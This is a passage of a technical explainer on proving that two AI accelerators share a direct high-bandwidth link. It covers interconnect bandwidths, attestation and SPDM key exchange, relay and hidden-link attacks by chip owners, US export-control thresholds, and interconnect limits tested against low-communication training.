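# Proving that two AI accelerators share a direct high-bandwidth link

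## Accelerator links and what it means to prove one

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) from NVIDIA or AMD, or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers train large models on thousands of accelerators at once, which exchange intermediate results throughout training. Within a server or rack, they usually do this over a scale-up network, a set of very fast links made for traffic among accelerators. Between racks, they use a scale-out network, the slower Ethernet or InfiniBand that servers reach through network cards.

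Some proposed rules for AI chips depend on which accelerators share a direct high-bandwidth connection, called a scale-up link. Anyone who applies such a rule from outside the data centre has to check an adjacency claim, which states that two identified accelerators share a scale-up link. The prover, usually the chips' owner, makes the claim and must convince the verifier. The verifier can use several kinds of evidence: cryptographic proof of which chips are at the two ends, the round-trip time of a message, the amount of data the path carries before a deadline, and the distinctive electrical or optical properties of the connection. Engineers have built little of this for accelerators. Much of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from smartcards, trusted computing modules, the Tor anonymity network and the security of chiplets (small dies that manufacturers assemble into one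 package), and results from those fields do not always apply to accelerators.

### Why training needs fast links

A trillion-parameter model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 2,000 GB, while a Rubin GPU, from NVIDIA's current generation, holds 288 GB. Storing the parameters alone therefore takes seven such chips, and training adds working data. So developers divide the model among chips. They also divide the computation, because one chip would take far too long.

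How much the links matter depends on how the chips divide the work. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips keeps a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the examples, and averages its proposed corrections (the gradients) with those of the other copies, typically once per training step. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across chips, which then have to combine partial results in layer after layer of the network. Expert parallelism suits models made of many sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. The experts sit on different chips, so each piece of text has to travel to the right ones and back.

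*TASP* (2025), a paper on splitting long sequences among accelerators, states that tensor and expert parallelism require high bandwidth and low latency between any pair of devices, and that many pairs must be able to communicate at once without interference. The chips also depend on one another. In TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*, Google's Amin Vahdat said of training across tens of thousands of chips that "if any one chip fails, computation stops."

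*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls high-bandwidth communication a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems. It also cautions that decentralised training methods, which work over slower links, are improving and could make a cluster's boundaries hard to determine, which would affect any rule based on high-bandwidth links.

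### The paths between two chips

Data can leave an accelerator through a scale-up port, the host or a network card. NVIDIA's scale-up link is NVLink, AMD's is Infinity Fabric and Google's is its inter-chip interconnect. UALink is another scale-up link design. The host is the server's ordinary processor, which an accelerator usually reaches over PCI Express (PCIe), a general-purpose bus. One accelerator can write data into the host's memory and another can read it from there. The network card connects the server to other servers.

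Published bandwidths for these paths follow different conventions. NVIDIA's technical description of Rubin gives 3.6 TB/s per GPU for NVLink 6 and 256 GB/s for sixth-generation PCIe, both counting the two directions together. Network speeds by convention count one direction, in bits instead of bytes, so the 1.6 Tb/s of network bandwidth in the same document is 200 GB/s each way. Comparing a two-direction figure with a one-direction figure overstates NVLink's advantage. NVIDIA's guide to the previous generation, Blackwell, describes NVLink at 1.8 TB/s per GPU as 36 times faster than 400 Gb/s Ethernet, but NVLink carries 900 GB/s each way and the Ethernet link 50 GB/s, so it is 18 times faster when both are measured in one direction.

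NVIDIA has also changed its Rubin figures. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026), NVIDIA lowered the NVLink 6 figure on its product page from 3.6 to 3 TB/s without an announcement, and archived copies show that the edit was made between 1 and 11 September 2026. The page now also lists 0.45 TB/s of networking per GPU, counted in both directions, up from the 0.4 TB/s implied by the launch figure. NVIDIA has not explained the increase, but counting the 800 Gb/s infrastructure processor that four GPUs share in each tray would account for it exactly.

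| Connection | Published figure per chip | Directions counted | Each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink 6 (Rubin), at launch | 3.6 TB/s | both | 1,800 GB/s |
| NVLink 6 (Rubin), since September 2026 | 3 TB/s | both | 1,500 GB/s |
| PCIe Gen6 to the host (Rubin) | 256 GB/s | both | 128 GB/s |
| Network cards (Rubin), at launch | 1.6 Tb/s | one | 200 GB/s |
| Networking (Rubin), current listing | 0.45 TB/s | both | 225 GB/s |
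| NVLink 5 (Blackwell) | 1.8 TB/s | both | 900 GB/s |
| Google TPU v6e, all four ports | 800 GB/s | both | 400 GB/s |

According to the current listing, a Rubin GPU can send nearly twelve times as much over NVLink as over PCIe, and nearly seven times as much as over the network. The PCIe figure is slightly uncertain because the live notes in ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) list a fifth-generation host interface, which would halve the PCIe bandwidth, but NVIDIA's own document is the better source.

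Some GPUs have a faster connection to the host than PCIe. In the Vera Rubin superchip, a module with two GPUs and one host processor, NVLink-C2C connects the GPUs to the processor at 1.8 TB/s for the module, counting both directions. The two GPUs can therefore exchange data through the host at much higher bandwidth than PCIe allows, and a verifier who assumed that every host path is slow would underestimate it.

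A link's rated bandwidth is an upper limit. On a Blackwell system in confidential mode, where the hardware encrypts traffic, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports a sustained 510 GB/s from one GPU to another over NVLink, a little over half the rated 900 GB/s. This was still two orders of magnitude faster than the path through the host. With NVLink switched off, the communication software fell back to a route that carried about 10 MB/s. These measurements come from real accelerators, but they overstate the gap on an ordinary server because confidential mode greatly slows the host path.

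### What counts as direct

Some systems connect accelerators directly, using a wire with a chip at each end. *TASP* describes the AMD MI300X, Huawei Ascend 910B and Intel Gaudi 3 as coming in groups of eight, with a link between every two chips. NVIDIA sells a four-GPU module, the Vera Rubin NVL4, whose GPUs are connected by an NVLink bridge. Google's TPU v6e uses a two-dimensional torus, a grid whose edges wrap around, so each chip has links to four neighbours and passes traffic for the rest along the grid. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, Google's 2026 training chip, the TPU 8t, uses a three-dimensional torus, while the TPU 8i uses a different layout called Boardfly.

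In NVIDIA's large racks, GPUs connect through switches instead of directly to each other. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, all 72 GPUs connect to 36 NVLink switch chips, and data crosses one switch on the way from any GPU to any other. NVIDIA lists 36 links per Rubin GPU, which is consistent with one link to each switch, so the "link" between two GPUs is a set of parallel paths through the switches.

Two accelerators can communicate at full link speed without being directly wired to each other. The NVL72 has 2,556 pairs of GPUs, and none are directly wired, but any pair can communicate at full NVLink speed through the switches. In a full pod of 256 TPU v6e chips, only 512 of the 32,640 pairs share a link. The bandwidth figures are totals for each chip, so the bandwidth between two chips depends on how they are connected. A GPU in the NVL72 can use all its NVLink bandwidth to communicate with one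 other GPU. In an eight-chip mesh with equal links, each pair has a seventh of each chip's total. A TPU v6e has 100 GB/s each way to each neighbour, if Google's figure divides evenly over the four ports.

A usable adjacency claim therefore has to name the parts allowed on the path. For a proof, a direct link is a scale-up connection between two accelerators that contains only those named parts: a cable, perhaps a retimer (a small chip that cleans up a signal and sends it on), or one known switch. A switch receives and forwards data, as an attacker's hidden relay would, so the verifier needs to identify the switch as well as the two accelerators. NVIDIA's current scale-up fabric runs on copper, which limits the length of the link and gives the verifier some help for now, though optical links would loosen that limit.

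The claim also needs a date, because a proof from last month may not describe the current system. NVLink 6 can route traffic around a switch that has gone offline, Google's TPU 8t system routes around faulty links during a job, and operators of large clusters routinely replace broken chips.

### Keys, attestation and challenges

Before testing the path, the verifier must know which chips are taking part, and it usually identifies them by their digital signatures. Each chip signs messages with a private key, a secret number that ideally never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a message was signed with that private key and has not been altered. A certificate, signed by the manufacturer or by a key the manufacturer has certified, ties the public key to a particular genuine device.

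Attestation, which builds on this, is a signed report from a chip about its identity, firmware and configuration. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential-computing design, describes how it works on the company's GPUs. The GPU derives an attestation key from a secret fused into the silicon and measurements of specific firmware. A longer-lived device identity key signs the certificate for that attestation key, and three more certificates lead from the device up to NVIDIA's root. The verifier checks the chain of five certificates, obtains the report, checks its signature, and then examines the measurements and the recorded firmware and driver versions.

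NVIDIA built this to protect customers' data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which a remote party verifies the software on both the processor and the GPU before the GPU releases its session keys. In this setup, the hardware also encrypts NVLink traffic on multi-GPU systems. An adjacency proof would use the same verification and encryption for a different purpose.

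A report by itself could be an old recording, so verifiers send a challenge, an unpredictable number that the signed response must incorporate. A correct response shows that something with access to the private key was active after the challenge went out, but not where it was. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware mechanisms for regulation and treaties, describes how proposals for locating chips also time the response. Trusted servers measure the delay, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. Using this method between two accelerators a metre or so apart requires far finer timing.

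The survey also notes, citing the research organisation RAND, that NVIDIA's H100 GPU already contains counters for the traffic on its NVLink and PCIe ports. A signed counter reading would show a verifier that data moved through a port, but not which device was at the other end.

### Who would ask for a proof

The clearest case for adjacency proofs comes from what O'Gara and colleagues call verifiable cluster configuration. Suppose a regulator requires developers to report how much computation went into a training run, and the chips produce signed measurements of their own activity. Each measurement may be accurate and the total still wrong, because the developer can submit reports from only half the chips. The regulator can check that the reports are complete only if it knows which accelerators belonged to the cluster. Adjacency proofs help identify those accelerators, and they disclose wiring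 instead of model weights or training data, which makes them easier for a company to accept than an inspection of its work.

Operators already have software that displays a cluster's layout. NVIDIA, for example, has tools at the level of the training framework, the network and the whole cluster. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether such software can resist cheap tampering by the people who run it. Individual components are harder to tamper with but have little information about the layout. A host processor has access to its own PCIe and network interfaces but may have no information about the wider topology, and switches and network cards receive information only about the devices plugged into them. A verifier who wants the full topology must therefore assemble it from local facts, the smallest of which is a proof about one pair of chips.

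States could be verifiers too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers agreements that would require chips to sit in small pods with fast links inside and very slow links outside, so that a large training run might take a hundred times longer than on a normal network. Both sides would want evidence that the pods are connected as declared. Export-control authorities and chip makers have narrower interests. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought gaming GPUs in bulk and connected them for AI training, against NVIDIA's terms of service.

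Cloud customers face this problem too, because a tenant who pays for eight GPUs joined by NVLink sees only what the provider's software displays. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, built a test that a tenant can run without special privileges or a vendor's key. It times memory reads from different parts of a GPU. On NVIDIA's B200, which consists of two dies in one package, it detected the extra 15.5 nanoseconds that a read takes when it crosses from one die to the other. This result concerns the inside of a single GPU, not links between GPUs, but it shows that physical layout on a real accelerator can leave a timing trace that ordinary software can detect.

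### How much the owner controls

A chip is honest here if its private key has never leaked and it runs the firmware its attestation reports. It is compromised if its owner has extracted the key or can make the hardware sign anything. What a test can prove depends heavily on how many of the two chips are honest.

A hostile owner of two honest chips cannot forge their signatures but controls everything around them, including the cables, host computers, switches and the chips' locations. The owner can make distant chips look adjacent with a relay attack, forwarding their genuine messages over some other route. Because the signatures remain valid, only the delay, bandwidth or physical properties of the path can reveal the relay.

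If one chip is compromised, the honest chip's measurements are still accurate, but they give the distance to whatever holds the other chip's key, which may not be the other accelerator. The owner may have copied the key into a small device that sits beside the honest chip and answers promptly, while the compromised accelerator is in another building. A compromised chip can also depart from the protocol, for example by sending an answer before the whole challenge has arrived.

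If both chips are compromised and collude, their signed timings, counter readings and lists of neighbours may all be fabricated, so the owner could produce a flawless transcript even if no link exists. The verifier then needs evidence from a source outside the pair, such as a trusted switch, uncompromised neighbouring chips, instruments on the cable or a site visit.

Collusion is a concern even though extracting keys from a well-protected chip is hard. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could join two supposedly separate clusters by compromising only a few devices. Each cluster would train its own copy of the model using data parallelism, and the compromised devices would carry the averaged gradients between them.

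### Faking a link and hiding one

That bridge is meant to hide a link, whereas the relay attack is meant to fake one. A cloud provider who has sold an NVLink-connected server and delivered something cheaper wants to fake a link. So does an owner who must show that all the chips of a registered pod are still together when some have been moved elsewhere. An owner under a limit on cluster size wants to hide links, so the verifier must look for hidden links, which are undeclared fast paths between two known accelerators.

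Physical limits help a verifier detect a faked link much more than a hidden one. No owner can make a signal travel faster than light or send more data down a path than it can carry, so a sufficiently quick reply, or a sufficiently large transfer of unpredictable data before a deadline, is positive evidence about the path, provided the chips that measure it report accurately. A slow response proves almost nothing, because the chips may be far apart or the owner may have added delay or throttled a fast link for the duration of the test.

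Checking for a hidden link means accounting for every route out of a chip, including routes that weren't designed to link accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if a rule restricts the scale-up ports, an owner could send data between chips through PCIe and the host instead. They expect this to reduce performance, and suggest adding latency to PCIe connections as a further deterrent. For GPUs that share a host over NVLink-C2C, the performance loss could be considerably smaller, and a delay on PCIe would not affect that route.

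## Whether to prove physical wiring or communication capability

To say that two accelerators are connected can mean that a particular cable runs between them, or that they can exchange data at a particular speed. Whoever designs an adjacency proof has to decide which of these it should establish before choosing a test. There are at least four claims to choose from:

- a cable claim, that a named cable joins accelerator A to accelerator B
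- a delay claim, that a message can get from A to B in less than a stated time
- a minimum-bandwidth claim, that the path between A and B carries at least a stated amount of data per second
- a maximum-bandwidth claim, that no path between A and B carries more than a stated amount

None of the first three implies either of the others. A cable may be in place while the link runs at reduced speed or not at all. One thin wire between neighbouring chips gives a short delay but very little bandwidth, while a bundle of optical fibres between two buildings gives plenty of bandwidth but a longer delay. Proving any of the three also doesn't rule out some other, faster path between the chips.

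### What each claim is good for

Proving physical wiring suits a register in which developers declare how their clusters are connected. An inspector can compare the declared cables with the installed ones, and a mismatch shows that someone has changed the system. This fits the cluster reporting that O'Gara and colleagues describe.

Delay claims help establish whether chips are still together. An owner who moves half of a registered pod to another site can't avoid lengthening the round trip between the halves. But the delay doesn't show whether the chips could train a model together, which also requires bandwidth.

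Minimum-bandwidth claims are useful to people who want a fast link to exist. A cloud customer who pays for NVLink wants the data rate and has little reason to care which cable provides it. A regulator needs the same evidence if it counts accelerators as one cluster when they can exchange data above some rate.

Limits on cluster size or large-scale training require a maximum-bandwidth claim. This claim is by far the hardest to prove, because it means showing that no hidden link exists.

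### How export rules have treated links

For about a year, the main US export control on AI chips included a link-speed threshold. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. The first was a performance score of at least 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second reaches this score. The second was a total transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s across all the chip's inputs and outputs, excluding connections to volatile memory.

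The 600 GB/s threshold counted both directions, so it meant 300 GB/s each way. NVIDIA's NVLink figure for a Rubin GPU was 3.6 TB/s at launch, six times the threshold, and was later lowered to 3 TB/s, or five times. A separate threshold of 150 GB/s was enough by itself to bring a chip under the anti-terrorism controls that apply to countries such as Iran and North Korea.

This threshold was a simple maximum-bandwidth claim. If a chip's total bandwidth in and out is below 600 GB/s, no single path from it can carry more, whatever the owner plugs into it. Nobody had to visit a data centre to check, because the rule used the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. It also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a manufacturer could not comply by slowing a fast link with a setting the customer could reverse. But the rule did not limit how many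 slower chips a buyer could connect.

NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links, for sale in China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies the interconnect parameter as the one NVIDIA designed these chips around. The H800's NVLink ran at 400 GB/s in both directions combined, compared with 900 GB/s on the H100, while its performance on the arithmetic used for AI training was essentially the same.

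The best-known evidence on what this achieved comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training without tensor parallelism, which depends heavily on scale-up links. DeepSeek also sent each token to experts on at most four servers, reserved some of each GPU's processing units for communication, and overlapped communication with computation. The slower link did not prevent a large training run. It may have made the run more expensive, but DeepSeek did not report a matching run on H100s, so the size of any increase is unknown. Some of these measures also dealt with the InfiniBand network between servers, and the export rule can't account for all of them.

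The US government had dropped the threshold before DeepSeek published. In an October 2023 press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) announced that it was removing interconnect bandwidth as a parameter. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), explains that some chips outside the original controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Under it, a performance score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a data-centre chip, however slow its links. DIGITIMES (2023) lists both the A800 and the H800 among the products affected.

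The bureau still worried about buyers combining many chips, so it regulated performance density, which is the performance score divided by the chip's area. A chip with a score of only 1,600 now fell under the strictest tier if its density was at least 5.92, and a lower tier caught some less dense chips. An official quoted in Export Compliance Daily said the measure was aimed at "chiplet workarounds", in which a buyer strings smaller chips together to reach similar performance. The rule tries to prevent aggregation by controlling the individual chips, which an official can check from a specification sheet, rather than the connections between them.

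A separate part of the US rules defines supercomputers partly by their physical size. It covers systems that reach 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations per second) in double precision, or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). An explanatory note mentions "closely coupled" computing cores, and a commenter asked whether the type of interconnect mattered. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that the note adds no requirement and only describes a typical supercomputer, with thousands of cores in one location on a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers joined over long distances by the internet fall outside the definition. Of the four claims, a delay claim would come closest to proving what this definition requires, but a delay limits only the distance between two chips, while the definition concerns the volume of a whole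 system.

Link speed has since returned to the rules as a reporting requirement. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 2026, officials review applications to export certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. There is no limit on interconnect bandwidth, but the exporter must report it, and an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm it, if necessary on a sample from each batch.

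The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It covers data centres anywhere in the world that give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million points of total performance, which is about 570 chips at a score of 21,000 each. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the total can come from one data centre or from "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. The rule applies to the existing categories of controlled chip (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), which have depended on performance and density since 2023.

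As of late 2026, a chip's link speed does not decide whether US export controls apply to it. Connections between sites do matter under the new data-centre rule, but two sites can share a workload over a fairly slow link. As National Law Review describes the rule, an owner could not exclude a site from the total merely by proving that it had no fast link to the others.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

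Links play a larger part in proposals for verifying limits on training. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the "fixed set", which *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes as a small group of chips that have fast connections to each other but are hard to network with other chips. Such a group can run a model too large for one chip, but if the connections between groups are slow enough, the owner can't combine hundreds of groups into a cluster for large-scale training.

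To check a fixed set, a verifier has to know which chips belong to it and confirm a maximum bandwidth for every path that leaves it. Fast links inside the set are allowed. Checking membership could be fairly simple if each chip held a permanent list of its partners and refused to open a fast link to anything else, but then the set couldn't accept a replacement when a chip failed.

In a more flexible design, the chips would enforce a cap on the number of connected accelerators, and an authorised party could change the cap with a signed instruction. An owner could then replace a broken chip, and a regulator could lower the cap if smaller clusters became capable of more. But the verifier would have to trust the update mechanism, since anyone who obtained the signing key could lift the cap.

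Counting the connected chips is also difficult, because a chip can identify its immediate neighbours without having any information about the chips beyond them. If a cap counted only direct neighbours, an owner could build a cluster of any size by arranging the chips in a grid, as Google does with the TPU v6e. To count the whole cluster, the chips would have to exchange signed lists of their neighbours and combine them, and a compromised chip could omit some of its neighbours.

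### A test of interconnect limits

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the other half of the idea, the slow connection between groups, on real accelerators. Aaron Scher supervised the project. He and Lisa Thiergart had earlier suggested tentative bandwidth limits based on theoretical calculations.

A limit should work because copies of a model need to communicate during training but not during inference, when the finished model answers requests. In training, the copies have to average their gradients. For a model of 671 billion parameters, at two bytes each, every copy sends about 1.34 TB and receives the same amount at each step. If a step takes ten seconds, each copy needs about 260 GB/s, counting both directions. In inference, each copy only receives requests and returns answers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-GPU system serving the same model would produce about 1.4 MB/s of text, even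 under heavy use.

Their own test was far smaller, using two Microsoft Azure servers joined by a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link, each with two A100 GPUs. These A100s had no NVLink, so the two GPUs in a server communicated over PCIe. The results therefore come from accelerators but concern a scale-out network, and a limit on scale-up links would need its own test.

In the training runs, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. They split the parameters across all four GPUs, so the servers had to exchange parameters and gradients at every step. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s. When the servers instead answered text requests with Llama 2 70B, traffic averaged about 10 kB/s, some 200,000 times less.

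This contrast also held for images and video, even though a picture takes up far more data than a paragraph. At one request every two seconds, image generation produced peaks of about 700 kB/s. Short videos took so much computation that there were long gaps between transfers, and they caused less traffic than images. On this basis, Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a hard limit of 1 MB/s between servers. They also suggest an alert when more than 2 GB crosses the link in an hour.

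These limits are far below the traffic of ordinary training, but they leave little room for inference. An hour of image generation at 700 kB/s would move about 2.5 GB and set off the alert. The 1.4 MB/s estimated for text from a 72-GPU system is over the hard limit. A workable limit would have to depend on the size of the pod and the kind of requests it serves, and raising it would also give a cheating owner more bandwidth.

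Loading a model would also be slow. Llama 2 70B takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so loading it at 1 MB/s would take about 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or having a server that the verifier trusts check the model before passing it on at full speed. Either would work for a model that changes once a month, but both create a fast path into the pod, and the verifier would have to make sure that nobody used it for gradients.

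The most serious weakness is that the monitor was software on the owner's machines. The researchers call their version "trivially spoofable" because the owner controls both the measurement and the report. It took readings every 15 seconds and did not monitor any network ports other than the main Ethernet port, though it also covered PCIe. Amodo, which worked on a similar prototype at the same time, ran its limiter on data processing units, which are separate processors that handle a server's network traffic. This takes the limiter off the main processor, but an owner with physical access could still add another cable.

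Sarbakysh and Moskvin also did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, and they warn that the limit may not stop either. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Most of this work is inference, with a small amount of conventional training, so it may cause much less traffic between servers. LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of a model's weights, also reduces traffic. The models in the experiment were also small enough to fit on one or two GPUs, whereas production systems spread a single copy of a model over dozens.

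### Training with less communication

Rules about links are based on the assumption that training needs fast ones. Researchers have been working to reduce that need, partly so that developers can train a model across distant sites. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps without communicating with the others. The groups then average their changes and resume training from the result.

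Sarbakysh and Moskvin used DiLoCo to simulate an owner trying to evade the limit. Each server trained Llama 3.1 8B separately and contacted the other only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, and the link carried no traffic except for spikes of 0.15 to 0.2 GB/s. The monitor still flagged the run because the spikes were at least 150 times the limit.

It's less clear that the limit would have stopped this run. The original 10 TB takes about an hour and a half to send at 2 GB/s, and would take nearly four months at 1 MB/s. The 100 GB that DiLoCo sent would take only 28 hours at 1 MB/s, or 50 hours if the owner also kept below the hourly alert. An owner who spread the exchanges out evenly could therefore avoid setting off either alarm, if the training method tolerated the delay. This model is small, though, and evasion would be harder with a larger one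 because the amount to send grows with the number of parameters.

For the 671-billion-parameter model, a single exchange at 1 MB/s would take more than 15 days. At ten seconds each, the 500 steps between exchanges would take less than an hour and a half, so waiting for exchanges would make the run take over 250 times as long. If the limit were doubled to suit a larger pod, the run would still take more than 100 times as long. This agrees with Sarbakysh and Moskvin's view that a reasonable limit would make large training runs impractically slow.

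But that factor depends on the training method. If a developer compressed each exchange to a quarter of its size and made exchanges a tenth as often, the slowdown would fall from over 250 times to about seven. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they don't know whether so large a model would still learn well under those conditions. A regulator could lower the limit in response to each improvement, but only down to the traffic that ordinary inference needs. Once training needs no more traffic than that, a limit on volume can't distinguish training from inference.

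Better training methods would reduce how much a regulator can infer from an adjacency proof, but the proof would still be true, because whether two accelerators share a link doesn't depend on the software they run. Today the absence of fast links between two groups of chips is good evidence that they aren't training a very large model together. Every reduction in the communication that training needs weakens that evidence.

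### Choosing what to prove

The case for proving wiring is mostly practical. Proving wiring keeps the developer's model and data private, and cables stay in place between inspections. A wiring rule is also unambiguous, and it doesn't need to be renegotiated each time a new training method appears.

The regulator cares about communication capability, and wiring is only a proxy for it. A rule that counted only direct cables between accelerators would miss NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, one of the most powerful systems on the market, because its GPUs connect through switches, while counting only NVLink cables would miss a route through the host.

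A bandwidth threshold avoids this, since it applies equally to a cable, a switch, an optical link or a route through the host's memory. Its weaknesses are that someone has to choose the number and that manufacturers can design products to fall just below it, as Nvidia did with the H800 within a year of the 600 GB/s threshold. But the H800 is poor evidence against interconnect limits in general, because its NVLink could still carry 200 GB/s each way, 200,000 times the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose, and the export rule didn't limit the number of chips.

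Capability also differs from use. A traffic monitor records how much data the owner sent during the monitored period, but it can't show how much the hardware could carry with the limiter switched off. The 2022 export rule dealt with this by counting what a chip was "programmable to have". A verifier in a data centre could similarly ask what the installed parts could carry if the owner removed every software restriction.

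It is probably better to write the rule in terms of bandwidth and use wiring as part of the evidence. For a minimum-bandwidth claim, the owner declares the parts on the path and the verifier tests whether the path delivers the stated rate. For a maximum-bandwidth claim, the strongest evidence is that the parts physically can't exceed the stated rate. The Ethernet link in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment could carry 12.5 GB/s each way, which is 12,500 times their software limit of 1 MB/s. If the owner replaced it with a 100 Mb/s port, disabling the software limit would increase the bandwidth by a factor of at most about 12, and an inspector could confirm the type of port by looking at the hardware.

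## Authenticating the two ends of a link

A signed report can identify a chip, but the verifier must also know that the two chips at the ends of the link are the ones named in the claim. The standard tool for this is link-level authentication, in which the chips prove their identities to each other, agree on a secret session key, and use it to encrypt and check their traffic. Public standards cover all of these steps for PCIe devices, and NVIDIA sells GPUs that carry out some of them. But two chips can complete every step without sharing a direct link.

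### Agreeing on a key

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a public standard from the industry body DMTF, sets out how hardware components identify themselves. Usually a host uses it to check the devices plugged into it, but two accelerators could exchange the same messages. If chip A opens a session with chip B, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A and B agree on a version of the protocol and on algorithms for signatures, hashing and encryption.
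2. A requests B's certificate chain and checks that it leads to a root certificate that A already trusts.
3. A sends a random number and a temporary public value for the key exchange.
4. B replies with its own random number and temporary public value, and signs the exchange up to that point with its private key.
5. A confirms with a code that only a holder of the new key can compute. If B also requires proof of identity, A supplies a certificate chain and a signature of its own.
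6. A can then send a nonce, SPDM's term for an unpredictable challenge, and ask for B's measurements. B returns hashes of its firmware and configuration, along with the nonce and a signature.

The key exchange is a form of Diffie-Hellman. In the original version, both sides know a large prime *p* and a number *g*. A picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g^a* by *p*. B picks a secret number *b* and sends *g^b* mod *p*. Each raises the value it receives to the power of its own secret, modulo *p*, and both get *g^(ab)* mod *p*. An eavesdropper has no practical way to compute this result from the two values sent.

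Without signatures, a device in the middle could run one key exchange with A and another with B, then decrypt and re-encrypt all traffic between them. Signing prevents this because B's signature covers the public values B sent and received. If the device in the middle has replaced either value, the signature doesn't match what A sent and received, and A ends the session.

An accelerator link needs signatures from both chips, but SPDM makes the first chip's signature optional. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes how NVIDIA's H100 uses SPDM for a session between the driver on the host processor and a controller inside the GPU, rather than between two GPUs. The driver and controller derive 44 keys from one master secret, and all 44 protect traffic between the host and the GPU. Encrypting traffic among GPUs would require separate keys for each pair, and a server with eight GPUs has 28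 pairs.

### Encrypting the traffic

Once the chips share a key, they need a cipher that detects changes to a message as well as hiding its contents. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. The sender uses the key and a 96-bit number that changes for every message to produce the encrypted message and an authentication tag. The receiver computes the tag again and rejects the message if even one bit has changed. It also keeps its own count of messages instead of relying on the sender's number, so a replayed message fails the check.

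PCIe has a similar scheme called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). The devices first open an SPDM session and use it to load keys into their ports. Each key-loading message contains a key and specifies the port, traffic stream and direction it applies to. The port hardware then encrypts each packet's contents and adds a tag that covers the contents and the header. Anyone on the wire can read the header but can't change it without being detected.

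IDE has two forms, which treat the switches in a scale-up network differently. Link IDE protects one hop between neighbouring ports, so a switch on the path has to decrypt each packet and encrypt it again. Selective IDE protects packets from one device to the other, and switches forward them without having the key. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that, for Selective IDE, any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU should support IDE "flow through".

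Hop-by-hop encryption requires every switch to authenticate itself, which tells the verifier more about the path, but the chips' owner then has to trust the switches with unencrypted data. End-to-end encryption removes that need, but the two accelerators can't tell from the encrypted traffic how many switches it crossed. UALink's specification also provides for encrypting and authenticating traffic between accelerators, through a feature called UALinkSec. What this feature could show about the path also depends on whether encryption is hop-by-hop or end-to-end.

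These guarantees depend on correct implementation. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, has warned that IDE itself may let someone with physical or low-level access to the interface craft packets that make the receiver accept stale or corrupted data. Manufacturers have to apply a correction to the PCIe 6.0 standard, and users need the resulting firmware updates.

An encrypted channel does not necessarily hide everything. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that the commands passing between an H100 and its host were encrypted, but most of the accompanying metadata was not. An attacker could alter some of this metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The experiment concerned the host connection, not NVLink, but a designer of link authentication would have to check for the same gap.

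### What NVIDIA's GPUs do

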